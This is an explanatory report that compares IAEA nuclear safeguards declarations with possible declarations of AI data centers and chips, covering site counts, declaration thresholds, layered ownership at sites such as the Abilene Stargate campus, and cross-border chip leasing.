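# Declaring AI data centers and nuclear facilities: how number, ownership and commercial turnover compare

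## Who declares what under nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A government declares what nuclear material it holds and where, and IAEA inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would have governments declare data centers and AI chips in a similar way, but no international body collects such declarations at present. Nuclear safeguards are the obvious model, and their usefulness depends on how similar the two industries are in how many sites they have, who owns them and how fast the facts about them change.

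Most states declare under one or both of two model texts. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a chapter of a briefing book on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), reprints both in full. The older text, from 1972, is the model for the comprehensive safeguards agreement that every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT must conclude with the IAEA. The model Additional Protocol, from 1997, expands what a state reports and where inspectors may go. Each state decides whether to adopt it.

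### From plant records to a state declaration

A comprehensive agreement covers all the uranium, thorium and plutonium in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. Full accounting begins once uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel, so it excludes ore in a mine. A state can also ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts, such as up to ten metric tons of natural uranium across the whole country.

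Reporting starts with the operator. When a fuel plant receives a shipment of enriched uranium, its staff weigh the material and log the batch's identifying mark, its total uranium, the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235, the date and the sender. The plant also keeps operating records, including how it calibrated its instruments and carried out its last stock count. The agreement obliges the state, not the company, to arrange for these records and preserve them for at least five years, and the state passes the duty on through its laws and licenses.

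Operators report to a national authority, usually a nuclear regulator or a ministry. In some regions a shared body does this work, as Euratom does for the European Union. Each state must run a system of accounting and control built from "material balance areas". A material balance area is a plant, or part of one, where staff can measure every transfer in or out and determine the whole stock when needed. The authority collects the operator reports for each area, investigates differences between the amounts that shippers record and receivers measure, and compiles the state declaration.

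The state then submits the declaration to the IAEA. An initial report lists all the nuclear material in the country. After that, the state reports each change in the stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened, and sends a balance after every physical stock count. If material may have gone missing, the state must send a special report without delay. The state also supplies design information for each facility: its purpose, capacity, location and general layout, the path that nuclear material takes through it, and the operator's accounting procedures. For a new plant, the IAEA must receive this information before any nuclear material enters the building.

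The accounts come down to a short calculation for each material balance area:

- book inventory = last physical inventory + increases − decreases
- material unaccounted for = book inventory − new physical inventory

Suppose a store held 1,000 kg of uranium at the last count, then received 200 kg and shipped 150 kg. Its book inventory is 1,050 kg. If the new count comes to 1,048 kg, then 2 kg are unaccounted for. That might be theft or ordinary measurement error, so the IAEA states the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for. The method works because every movement of nuclear material leaves a record at both ends. One area should receive what another ships, and when more than one effective kilogram (a unit explained below) crosses a border, both the exporting and the importing state must notify the IAEA.

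IAEA inspectors verify a state's declarations by comparing its reports with the plant's records, taking their own measurements, and using cameras and seals to learn whether anyone has moved material between visits. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, which can show activity at places that no government has declared.

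The IAEA must make full use of the state's own accounting and avoid duplicating it, although it still makes independent measurements. How well the national system works affects how often inspectors come. Under the model agreement, the criteria for judging that system include how promptly the state reports and how far plant operators are functionally independent of it. Safeguards therefore depend heavily on the competence of national authorities, and the IAEA trains them. Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined its capacity-building program in 2024.

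The IAEA inspects some of what a state declares more closely than the rest. According to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a group of analysts for each state identifies the routes by which that state could obtain material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take. Routes of two years or less count as near term, and those of five years or more count as long term. The Agency checks short routes, and routes through sensitive material such as separated plutonium, more often and more intensively. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states.

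The model agreement defines a nuclear facility as a reactor, a critical facility (a very low-power assembly for experiments), a plant for conversion, fuel fabrication, enrichment or reprocessing, or a separate store. Any other place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material also counts. The effective kilogram weights material by its relevance to weapons. One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so one effective kilogram equals 25 kg at 20% enrichment or 400 kg at 5%. For natural uranium, it equals ten metric tons.

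Places such as hospitals, universities and factories that customarily use one effective kilogram or less of nuclear material are called locations outside facilities (LOFs). For these, the state gives only a general description of the use, the address, the user's name and the accounting procedures. This keeps small users in the safeguards system without requiring the state to supply as much information about a hospital as about an enrichment plant.

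### What the Additional Protocol adds

Material accounts can show whether a declaration is correct, but they are much less useful for judging whether it is complete, because an undeclared plant has no accounts to check. The Additional Protocol addresses this by extending declarations to buildings, equipment and activities that may involve no nuclear material.

Under the protocol, the state describes every building on a nuclear site and its use, and supplies a map. It reports the location, status and estimated capacity of uranium mines. It also reports fuel-cycle research that the government funds, authorizes or controls, even if the researchers handle no nuclear material. It gives the scale of operations at firms that make certain listed items, such as centrifuge components. It reports the quantity, destination and date of exports of specified equipment, and the importing state must confirm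 these details if the Agency asks. The declaration also includes the state's approved plans for its nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years.

When research on enrichment, reprocessing or the treatment of certain wastes takes place without government money or control, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to inform the Agency about it. The drafters evidently accepted that a government may not know everything private laboratories on its territory are doing. Because private companies do much of the work in AI, this clause may be a closer precedent for AI than the strict accounting of uranium.

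The protocol also gives inspectors complementary access, which is short-notice entry to locations beyond those they check routinely. The Agency may use it to look for signs of undeclared material or activities, to settle a question about a declaration, or to confirm that a facility declared closed has closed. It normally gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site where inspectors are already at work. The protocol forbids the Agency to verify this wider information "mechanistically or systematically", so complementary access is a selective check rather than an audit of everything declared.

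For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA can at most conclude that the *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can, after a long evaluation, extend that conclusion to *all* nuclear material in the country. In a statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the EU (2026) counted 75 states for which the Agency had drawn this broader conclusion and another 63 with a protocol in force for which the evaluation was still under way. Both conclusions depend on access. In 2025, for example, the Agency could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had earlier declared at several of its facilities (EU, 2026).

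### Which governments declare

According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on June 30, 2025, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols. The EU noted in June 2026 that Guinea and Somalia had since brought both into force, which makes 193 states with agreements and 146 with protocols if nothing else has changed. The Agency applies safeguards in slightly fewer states because North Korea does not admit inspectors. Elbalad News' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian report on the Agency's annual statement, gives the number as 190 for 2025. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, gave 192 in July 2026, which fits the two additions.

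In all these cases, the state makes the declaration to the IAEA. A utility or fuel company must report to its national authority, which reports to the Agency. State representatives may accompany inspectors, and disputes over access are between the government and the IAEA. The Agency therefore receives declarations from about 190 governments, however many companies are involved. Companies also cooperate with the Agency without becoming declarants. Madden, a safeguards evaluator there, describes efforts to have designers plan for cameras, seals and measurements before a reactor is built. This spares the operator costly changes later and helps inspections run smoothly.

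Many of the 190 governments have very little to declare. In mid-2025, 99 states had a small quantities protocol in operation, which simplifies safeguards for countries with minimal or no nuclear material. The original version suspended the state's initial report and the IAEA's right to verify anything in the country. The IAEA's board judged this a weakness in 2005 and approved a stricter text, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about states that keep the old one. Elbalad News reported that 11 such states remained by the end of 2025.

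The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each has a voluntary offer agreement, under which the state offers certain civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses which of them to safeguard. The agreement allows the state to withdraw material from safeguards later. The IAEA's finding on the five states for 2024 therefore covered only nuclear material "in selected facilities". The Additional Protocol is also weaker for them, because each chooses which of the model protocol's measures to accept. India, Israel and Pakistan, which remain outside the NPT, have agreements that cover only particular facilities or material.

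The duty to declare everything applies to states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The United States and China, whose participation an AI agreement would need most, have never accepted that duty for their own nuclear industries. The nuclear record shows that comprehensive declarations can work across more than 180 countries, but it offers much less evidence that the most powerful states would make them.

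### What an AI declaration would contain

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as the graphics processors that Nvidia sells for data centers. Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and their power supply and cooling. Some data centers belong to hyperscale operators, the largest cloud and internet companies, which run many of them. Others offer colocation, in which the owner rents out space, power and cooling to customers who install their own computers. A cloud company sells the use of computers over a network and groups its data centers into cloud regions, geographic areas that usually contain several of them. A customer normally picks a region and does not learn which building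 runs their work.

A data center declaration modeled on nuclear safeguards would list each site above some threshold, with its location, owner, operator and power capacity. Instead of an account of nuclear material, it would include a register of AI chips by type and number, with every delivery, transfer and removal. Following the Additional Protocol, the state might also declare chip factories, chip exports and data centers under construction. It might also have to name the companies that use the chips. Nuclear declarations seldom need this separate information because the operator that holds a reactor's fuel also burns it, whereas the chips in a rented data hall may serve a different customer every hour.

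## How many facilities there are on each side

The common contrast between a few hundred nuclear facilities and thousands of data centers depends on which sites one counts. In 2024 the IAEA carried out verification at more than 1,380 places, including hospitals and laboratories that use small amounts of nuclear material. Hyperscale operators run almost the same number of large data centers. Data centers are far more numerous only when the count includes smaller ones, so the comparison depends on the declaration threshold, the size above which a state must declare a site or a cluster of chips.

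### What the IAEA counts

IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) has the fullest breakdown by type. The Agency wrote it for its Board of Governors and restricted its distribution, but the blog Arms Control Law hosts a copy. The report's total of 1,314 matches the public figure in World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* (2019).

| Type | Number under safeguards, 2018 |
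|---|---|
| Power reactors | 257 |
| Research reactors and critical assemblies | 151 |
| Separate stores | 142 |
| Conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants | 91 |
| Other facilities | 80 |
| **All facilities** | **721** |
| Accounting areas containing LOFs | 593 |
| **Total** | **1,314** |

Only 55% of the total are facilities in the ordinary sense. "A few hundred" is a fair description of the reactors alone. Far fewer plants are of the kinds that matter most for weapons, with 19 that enrich uranium and 11 that reprocess spent fuel.

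The other 593 entries are material balance areas containing LOFs. One area can contain several locations, so the number of places that hold nuclear material is probably higher than the total. Countries also seem to draw these areas differently. South Korea had 46 facilities and only two LOF areas, while Slovenia had three facilities and 14 LOF areas. South Korea probably groups many small users into one area, since Slovenia is unlikely to have seven times as many of them.

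For later years, the IAEA's summaries combine facilities and locations outside facilities (LOFs). The total was 1,367 in 2023 and more than 1,380 in 2024, continuing a slow rise. If the proportions of 2018 still hold, about 760 of the 2024 total are facilities.

These totals leave out most of the nuclear industry in the five nuclear-weapon states. The 2018 total of 721 facilities includes only 11 from those states, which the IAEA had selected for safeguards from the 417 that their governments had made eligible. Adding the other 406 would give 1,127, which is still too low because each government decides which facilities to offer. France, for example, runs more than 50 power reactors but had only 17 eligible facilities of all types. The number of civilian nuclear facilities worldwide is therefore well above a thousand, and military ones would add to it.

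The number of facilities is also a poor guide to how much each one matters. The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. In 2018 the eight facilities and three LOF areas in Jordan, Liechtenstein and Turkey held one significant quantity in total. The 11 selected facilities in the nuclear-weapon states held 35,139, or 17% of everything under safeguards. They also held about 90% of the safeguarded plutonium outside spent fuel and reactor cores.

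The IAEA also does not inspect every listed location each year. The largest group in the 2018 figures consists of Taiwan and 67 states for which the IAEA had reached its broader conclusion and adapted its inspections accordingly. Inspectors visited 381 of the group's 559 facilities but only 46 LOFs, although the group had 496 LOF areas. Small users make up nearly half of the entries in the nuclear system but take up little of the inspectors' time.

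### Counting data centers

Hyperscale operators ran 1,360 large data centers at the end of 2025, according to *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* by the market research firm Synergy Research Group. The firm estimates that hyperscale operators account for 48% of the world's data center capacity, colocation sites serving other customers for 20%, and enterprise data centers, which companies run on their own premises, for 32%.

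The count covers the biggest cloud and internet companies, 19 in the edition for 2024 and 21 in late 2025. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025) explains that the count excludes small installations that some companies advertise as cloud data centers, as well as announced capacity that has not been built. The figure is therefore a reasonable count of large working sites, but it would omit a large AI data center whose operator is not on the list of companies.

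Synergy's figures allow a rough estimate of how many other data centers exist. The 1,360 large sites hold 48% of capacity, which leaves 52% elsewhere. If the average site elsewhere had a certain fraction of the capacity of the average large hyperscale site, then:

- number of other sites = 1,360 × (52 ÷ 48) ÷ that fraction

If the fraction were one fifth, there would be about 7,400 other data centers. One tenth would give about 14,700, and one fiftieth about 74,000. These figures are illustrations, since Synergy gives no average size for the smaller sites, but they show why totals for "all data centers" can differ so widely. The total depends mostly on how small a server room can be and still count as a data center.

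Enterprise sites are the hardest to count. Synergy studies hyperscale operators company by company and follows more than 320 colocation companies, but it estimates enterprise capacity from sales of data center hardware. Those sales can show how much equipment companies have bought, but not where they installed it. A government would therefore have to find the enterprise sites itself, which hold nearly a third of the world's data center capacity, because it could not start its declaration of them from Synergy's list of operators.

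All these figures also include data centers that hold no AI chips. Hyperscale operators store files, run online shops and stream video, and a megawatt of equipment used for that work counts the same as a megawatt of AI chips. There must be fewer sites with large AI clusters than there are data centers, but there could be more than 1,360, because universities, government laboratories and ordinary companies own AI chips too. Synergy notes that generative AI has given enterprise capacity "something of a boost" after a long period of almost no growth.

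Counting only the AI sites requires combining several kinds of evidence. Satellite images and building permits can reveal a new campus with its own substation, but they are little help in finding a few hundred chips in an existing building. Company announcements tend to cover the projects that companies want investors or customers to know about. Cloud price lists show where customers can rent AI chips, but not how many chips there are or which buildings hold them, and they omit chips that the company keeps for its own work. Any count from such evidence is a minimum, and it is most reliable for the largest sites.

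### Why cloud regions make a poor unit

Cloud regions are an appealing unit of declaration because there are few of them and companies publish lists, but they are units of sale. Customers use them to see roughly where their data will be and what services they can rent there. The company decides where one region ends and the next begins, and it can add a new building to an existing region without changing the list.

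An inspector needs an address, but a region may consist of several data centers some distance apart, some of them in buildings that the cloud company leases. Suppose a state declared one region with 50,000 AI chips. An inspector who found 20,000 of them in one building could not tell whether the declaration was false or the other 30,000 were in another building. The state would have to supply a list of buildings, which would then serve as the real declaration.

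If the whole region were one material balance area, chips could also move between its buildings without any entry in the books. This may be acceptable for a summary of national capacity, but it would make it harder to establish which building held a given chip on a given day.

Finally, cloud regions cover only computing that companies sell. Meta, which ranks next after Amazon, Microsoft and Google in hyperscale capacity, built its data centers mainly for its own services. A list of cloud regions would miss these sites, along with enterprise data centers and the clusters of universities and government laboratories. The building or campus is a better unit, and the state could add the cloud region as a further detail.

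### How the threshold changes the number

A declaration threshold for AI could use electrical power or the number of chips, and it is easy to convert roughly between them. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, the network and the cooling about doubles that. At 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip, a one-gigawatt (GW) campus could run about 700,000 H100s, and a room with a 100 kW supply could run about 70. Newer chips generally draw more power and do more work, so the same power limit would correspond to fewer chips but more computing.

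The next table is an illustration, and every count and share in it is an estimate that follows from stated assumptions. It supposes that ten AI sites in the world have a capacity of 1 GW or more. Below them, it groups sites into bands, each covering a tenfold range of size, and follows two possible patterns:

- In the concentrated pattern, each band has five times as many sites as the band above. The sites are a tenth as large on average, so each band holds half as much computing capacity as the one above.
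- In the dispersed pattern, each band has ten times as many sites as the band above, so all bands hold the same amount of computing capacity.

If each of five bands has *r* times the capacity of the band above it, the top *k* bands hold (1 − *r*^*k*) ÷ (1 − *r*^5) of the total. *r* is one half in the concentrated pattern and one in the dispersed pattern, where the share is instead *k* ÷ 5.

| Declaration threshold | About how many H100s | Sites, concentrated (estimate) | Share of AI capacity, concentrated (estimate) | Sites, dispersed (estimate) | Share of AI capacity, dispersed (estimate) |
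|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 700,000 | 10 | 52% | 10 | 20% |
| 100 MW | 70,000 | 60 | 77% | 110 | 40% |
| 10 MW | 7,000 | 310 | 90% | 1,110 | 60% |
| 1 MW | 700 | 1,560 | 97% | 11,110 | 80% |
| 100 kW | 70 | 7,810 | 100% | 111,110 | 100% |

The shares are of total capacity in clusters of about 70 chips or more. The counts are proportional to the assumed number of the largest sites, so assuming five gigawatt-scale sites instead of ten would halve every count without changing the shares.

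In both patterns, most sites are small. Lowering the threshold from 1 MW to 100 kW adds 6,250 sites but only 3% of capacity in the concentrated pattern, and 100,000 sites and 20% of capacity in the dispersed pattern. A 10 MW threshold would list 310 sites in the concentrated pattern, less than half the number of nuclear facilities under safeguards in 2018. A 100 kW threshold would list about six to 80 times as many sites as the IAEA's entire total for 2024, depending on the pattern.

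The evidence is mixed on which pattern is closer to reality. For data centers of all kinds, Synergy's figures look more like the dispersed pattern. They show 1,360 large sites holding 48% of capacity, while in the table the largest 1,110 hold 60%. AI chips are probably more concentrated than ordinary servers. John Dinsdale, a chief analyst at Synergy, linked the sharp rise in the average size of new hyperscale sites to companies building for AI. But the renewed growth of enterprise capacity suggests that some AI chips are going into much smaller sites. The real distribution may well lie between the two patterns, with a list of large AI sites about as long as the nuclear list, plus many small clusters that outnumber any nuclear equivalent.

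### Where the sites are

In 2018, six countries had nearly half of the 721 nuclear facilities under safeguards: Japan had 125, Germany 67, South Korea 46, Ukraine 38, and Canada and Argentina 34 each. Many other states have none. At the end of 2024, 84 states had a revised small quantities protocol in operation, and the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) explains that a state with an existing or planned facility cannot have one.

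Data centers are even more concentrated. At the end of 2024 the United States held 54% of hyperscale capacity, which Synergy Research Group measured in megawatts of power for computing equipment. China and Europe each held roughly 15%. By late 2025 the American share was 55%, according to Synergy data in CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300*. The United States and China together hold about 70% of hyperscale capacity, and the British and French shares are part of Europe's 15%. These figures cover all uses of data centers, so they are only an approximate guide to where the AI chips are.

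Most of this capacity is in the nuclear-weapon states, the ones where the IAEA safeguards only selected facilities. The table shows the situation in 2018. The last column counts the days inspectors spent in the country, including travel and rest.

| State | Eligible facilities | Facilities selected by the IAEA | Inspectors' days in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 292 | 1 | 33 |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 3 | 307 |
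| China | 25 | 3 | 170.5 |
| Russia | 22 | 1 | 14 |
| France | 17 | 3 | 223 |
| **Total** | **417** | **11** | **747.5** |

The United States had more than twice as many facilities eligible for safeguards as Japan had under safeguards, but inspectors spent 33 days in the United States and about 2,850 in Japan. Coverage has changed little since then. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, reports a total of ten selected facilities across the five states in both 2023 and 2024.

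The IAEA safeguarded four of the 317 eligible facilities in the United States and China, which together have about 70% of hyperscale data center capacity. The number is low partly because nuclear safeguards exist to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, so the IAEA has limited reason to spend its budget in states that already have them. An AI agreement would have a different purpose, because countries would most want to check the conduct of those with the most AI chips. If an AI agreement copied the voluntary offers and opened the same proportion of sites to inspection, inspectors could visit about 13 of every 1,000 data centers in the two countries.

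Those 13 could still be disproportionately important if the inspecting body chose the largest sites, just as the 11 nuclear facilities held most of the safeguarded plutonium outside spent fuel and reactor cores. But a government could leave its most important AI sites out of its offer, and the inspectors would have no right to add them.

Full declarations from the United States would also be a larger task than any single state's nuclear declarations. If the country's share of large hyperscale data centers matched its share of capacity, it would have about 750 of the 1,360, more than all the nuclear facilities under safeguards worldwide in 2018. The real number may be lower, because American sites could be larger than average. Even so, one national authority might have to handle a list as long as the one the IAEA compiles from the reports of more than a hundred governments.

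There are far fewer companies than sites. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 58% of hyperscale capacity in late 2025, or about 28% of all data center capacity in the world. The next largest by capacity were Meta, Alibaba, Tencent, Oracle, Apple and ByteDance. The 21 companies that Synergy tracks average about 65 large data centers each. The national authorities of a few countries could therefore learn about nearly half of the world's data center capacity from about 20 operator reports. The rest is spread among hundreds of colocation companies and an unknown number of enterprises.

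## Who owns and controls a nuclear plant and an AI data center

A government can declare a site accurately only if someone knows the facts, has a legal duty to report them and is accountable for errors. At a nuclear plant, one organization usually meets all three conditions. At an AI data center, the building's owner may not know which chips are installed, and the company using them may not know which building they are in.

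### One license holder at each nuclear plant

Governments own much of the nuclear industry. State-controlled companies run the reactors of France (63 GW) and China (58 GW), according to Advisor Perspectives' *Nuclear's Role in the Global Electricity Mix* (2026). The state corporation Rosatom runs Russia's 36 reactors, which have a capacity of 27 GW according to CleanTechnica's *These 5 Countries Have 71% of World's Nuclear Power Capacity* (2025). The International Energy Agency (IEA), which is separate from the IAEA, attributes the state's large role partly to the cost of reactors. Nuclear Engineering International, reporting on the agency's work, wrote that state-owned companies can often borrow large sums at close to government rates. IEA (2024) found that these companies dominated nuclear investment in 2023. Their share of existing reactors is probably smaller than their share of investment,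 since just over half of the capacity under construction is in China.

Private ownership is common too. The United States has the largest fleet, at 97 GW, and companies with private shareholders own most of it. The main exception is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation. Most of Japan's reactors belong to regional utilities with private shareholders, although the government has held a controlling stake in Tokyo Electric Power since 2012. Private shareholders own most of Spain's nuclear industry. In December 2025, India's government introduced a bill to allow private operators. Japan had more facilities under safeguards in 2018 than any other country, so private ownership evidently doesn't prevent a full declaration.

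These countries all require a company to get a license before it operates a reactor. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 requires member states to place prime responsibility for safety on the license holder, and national rules generally require the same company to report for safeguards. Because the company must have its license before it receives fuel, the national authority knows who will report before there is any nuclear material to declare.

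A nuclear plant can have complicated ownership and still have a single operator. Four utilities own shares in the Vogtle plant in Georgia, but the license authorizes a fifth company, Southern Nuclear, to operate it. In 1986 Arizona Public Service sold part of its share in a reactor at the Palo Verde plant to investors' trusts, leased it back, and continued to operate the plant. In the European Union, Euratom legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian plants, but the plants' operators keep the accounts for this material. Investors and lenders can change, but in the United States nobody can transfer control of a reactor license without the regulator's written consent.

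AI data centers have no equivalent. An American developer normally needs land-use, construction and environmental permits, and a contract for electricity. These records can identify the building and who is paying for it, but they don't have to show who will own, run or use the chips.

### How much of their capacity companies own

Hyperscale operators hold 48% of the world's data center capacity. Almost 60% of their capacity is in data centers they built and own, according to Synergy Research Group, and they lease the rest. About 29% of world capacity is therefore in buildings they own and 19% in buildings they lease. Colocation for other customers accounts for another 20%, so for roughly two fifths of the world's capacity, one company provides the building and another installs the computers.

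The other three fifths are the hyperscale operators' own buildings and enterprise data centers. These are closer to nuclear plants, because the same company controls the building and the equipment. Amazon or Google could report the number of chips in a building it owns from its own records. If it rents those chips to thousands of customers, it would still need to decide how to describe their use.

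Synergy's shares cover all data centers, and separate ownership may be more common at the largest AI sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes the seven American sites of Stargate, a program to build data centers for the AI developer OpenAI. OpenAI will use all seven, but announcements from 2025 indicate that the cloud company Oracle will own the hardware at five and the investment company SoftBank at two. Five developers are constructing the buildings at the six sites outside Ohio. If each developer reported its own sites, the authority would receive five sets of operator reports for what OpenAI sees as one program.

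### What each party knows

In a rented data center, the tenant that installs the computers is often a cloud company, and some of its customers resell the computing. One company can fill several of these roles. The table shows what each party would normally know from its own role.

| Party | Number of chips | Location | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Unknown | The plot of land | Unknown |
| Building developer or owner | An upper limit, from the power supply | The building | The tenant's name |
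| Colocation operator | An estimate, from each tenant's power use | The hall, and often the rack | The tenants' names |
| Chip owner or lender that does not run the chips | The number bought or financed | The address in the contract | The company leasing the chips |
| Tenant running chips for its own work | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Cloud company | Exact | Exact | The customer's name and how heavily it uses the chips, but seldom the purpose |
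| Sub-tenant or reseller | The number it rents | Often only the cloud region | Its own customers' names |
| AI developer renting chips | The number it rents | Often only the cloud region | Exact |

Only a company that runs chips for its own work could complete a full declaration from its own records. At a rented site, the authority would have to combine the cloud company's chip count with the AI developer's account of what the chips are doing.

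The owner of the chips is often hard to identify. A cloud company can set up a subsidiary, known as a financing vehicle, that borrows money to buy chips and makes them available to the parent. If the parent gets into difficulty, the lender can claim the chips. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips in 2023. A lender usually wants a list of the equipment it could seize, and an authority could use that list to check an operator's report. But the lender has no staff in the building, so it may not know that a server has failed or moved.

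Customers can also own the chips that a cloud company runs for them. Oracle (2026) told investors in June that under many of its large AI contracts, customers had either paid for the chips in advance or bought them and supplied them to Oracle. This hardware came to $75 billion, which Oracle did not divide between the two arrangements. If owners had to declare their chips, Oracle would presumably declare those it bought with a customer's advance payment, while the customer would declare those it supplied, even if the chips were in adjacent racks and the same Oracle staff maintained both.

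Guarantors also have money at stake in a data center. In Ohio, SoftBank's company SB Energy will build and own an 8 GW data center for OpenAI, partly on federal land once used for uranium enrichment, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). Nvidia will supply all the chips and has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments. Fortune (2026) reported that the arrangement also protects the value of parts of the completed infrastructure if OpenAI defaults. Nvidia will have a large financial interest in a site it neither owns nor runs. Requiring everyone with such an interest to report would give the authority many more documents but little more information about the chips.

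### The layers at Abilene, Texas

The first Stargate campus, at Abilene in Texas, involves a different company at almost every level. It has eight buildings and a planned capacity of 1.2 GW. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were operating, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. By September Oracle had reported that six had been delivered, according to the *OpenAI* entry in Baxtel's industry directory.

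Crusoe, which built the data center, has a ground lease from Lancium for the 900-acre site in Lancium's development, according to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*. Lancium only finds the land and supplies the power infrastructure, according to Robb (2025) in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Lancium could tell an authority how much electricity the campus can receive, but it has no need to know what chips Oracle installs.

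The buildings belong to a joint venture of Crusoe, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a small firm that helped bring the others together. The partners arranged $15 billion for the project, including a $7.1 billion loan from the bank JPMorgan for the second phase, which consists of six of the eight buildings.

Oracle is the tenant and agreed to lease the site for 15 years, according to a Financial Times report summarized in DBTA's *Oracle Makes $40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas*. Deccan Chronicle's *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips* cites the same newspaper as reporting that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and lease the computing power to OpenAI. Stargate, the venture whose name is on the project, is not financially involved in the site, according to The Decoder's *Oracle drops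 $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility*, so an authority that sent its forms to Stargate would have contacted the wrong company.

The operator is not obvious either. Crusoe (2024) announced that it would design, build and operate the first two buildings. Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American regulators, describes its cloud as equipment that the company deploys and manages for customers. Baxtel lists OpenAI as the operator. Each company could reasonably be called the operator, because Crusoe runs the buildings, Oracle the computers and OpenAI the models. If a law required "the operator" to report without defining the term, the companies would be left to decide among themselves which of them it meant.

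For some time the public could not be sure who the tenant was. In October 2024 Crusoe called it only a large "Fortune 100" company. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported only that the tenant was reputedly Oracle, hosting work for OpenAI, and that Microsoft was said to be involved. In May 2025 the joint venture's lawyers still did not name the tenant in Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), although they confirmed that a single tenant had leased all 32 data halls. An authority with the power to demand the lease could have learned the name in a day, while one that relied on announcements would have had to use press reports.

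The developer is also a poor source for the number of chips. Crusoe (2025) stated that each building could operate up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, so the statement literally means 3.6 million chips per building and 28.8 million on the campus. The campus's 1.2 GW of power would then provide about 42 watts per chip, while an older H100 can draw 700. Epoch AI reads the statement as 50,000 chips per building. That gives 400,000 for the campus, which is also the number the Financial Times reported Oracle would buy. The mistake does little harm in a press release, but in a state declaration it would overstate the country's chips by more than 28 million.

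A building's owner also can't work out the number of chips from the power supply without knowing which model the tenant has installed. At 1.4 kW per chip, the right figure for the H100, a 1.2 GW campus could run about 860,000 chips, more than twice the reported 400,000. The newer chips and their equipment use more power, and each chip does about as much computing as 2.5 H100s.

The boundary of a site depends on which company reports it. In March 2026 Microsoft took over two planned buildings and a power plant next to the OpenAI campus after OpenAI declined to expand. Crusoe is developing both projects on the same tract of land, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). Crusoe could reasonably report one campus of ten buildings and 2.1 GW. If the companies running the computers reported instead, Oracle would list eight buildings and Microsoft two.

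Abilene is still simpler than many rented data centers because it has one tenant for all eight buildings and, as far as is publicly known, one main user. In an ordinary colocation building, dozens of tenants may each have a few racks, and some may rent their computers to other companies.

### Chips, owners and users in different countries

International leasing also raises the question of which government should declare the chips. Under a territorial rule, each state declares the chips on its territory, while under a control rule, it declares the chips that its companies control, wherever they are. Control could mean ownership or use, and the choice determines which state declares chips that a company in one country leases to a company in another.

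Datasection, a Japanese company, announced deals for 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for data centers in Osaka and Sydney, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Datasection identified the user only as one of the world's largest cloud companies. According to Wccftech, the Financial Times later named the customer as Tencent, a Chinese internet company, and reported that Tencent had contracts for much of this capacity through a third party. Datasection owns the chips and rents out their computing power, according to Benzinga (2025). When asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to a report that Asianet Newsable carried.

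A larger deal followed in October 2026, when Tencent agreed to pay Oracle $7 billion over five years to use about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026). The next table shows who would declare the chips in each case.

| Chips | Territorial rule | Control rule based on ownership | Control rule based on use |
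|---|---|---|---|
| Datasection's in Osaka | Japan | Japan | China |
| Datasection's in Sydney | Australia | Japan | China |
| Oracle's in Southeast Asia | The host countries | United States, if Oracle owns them | China |

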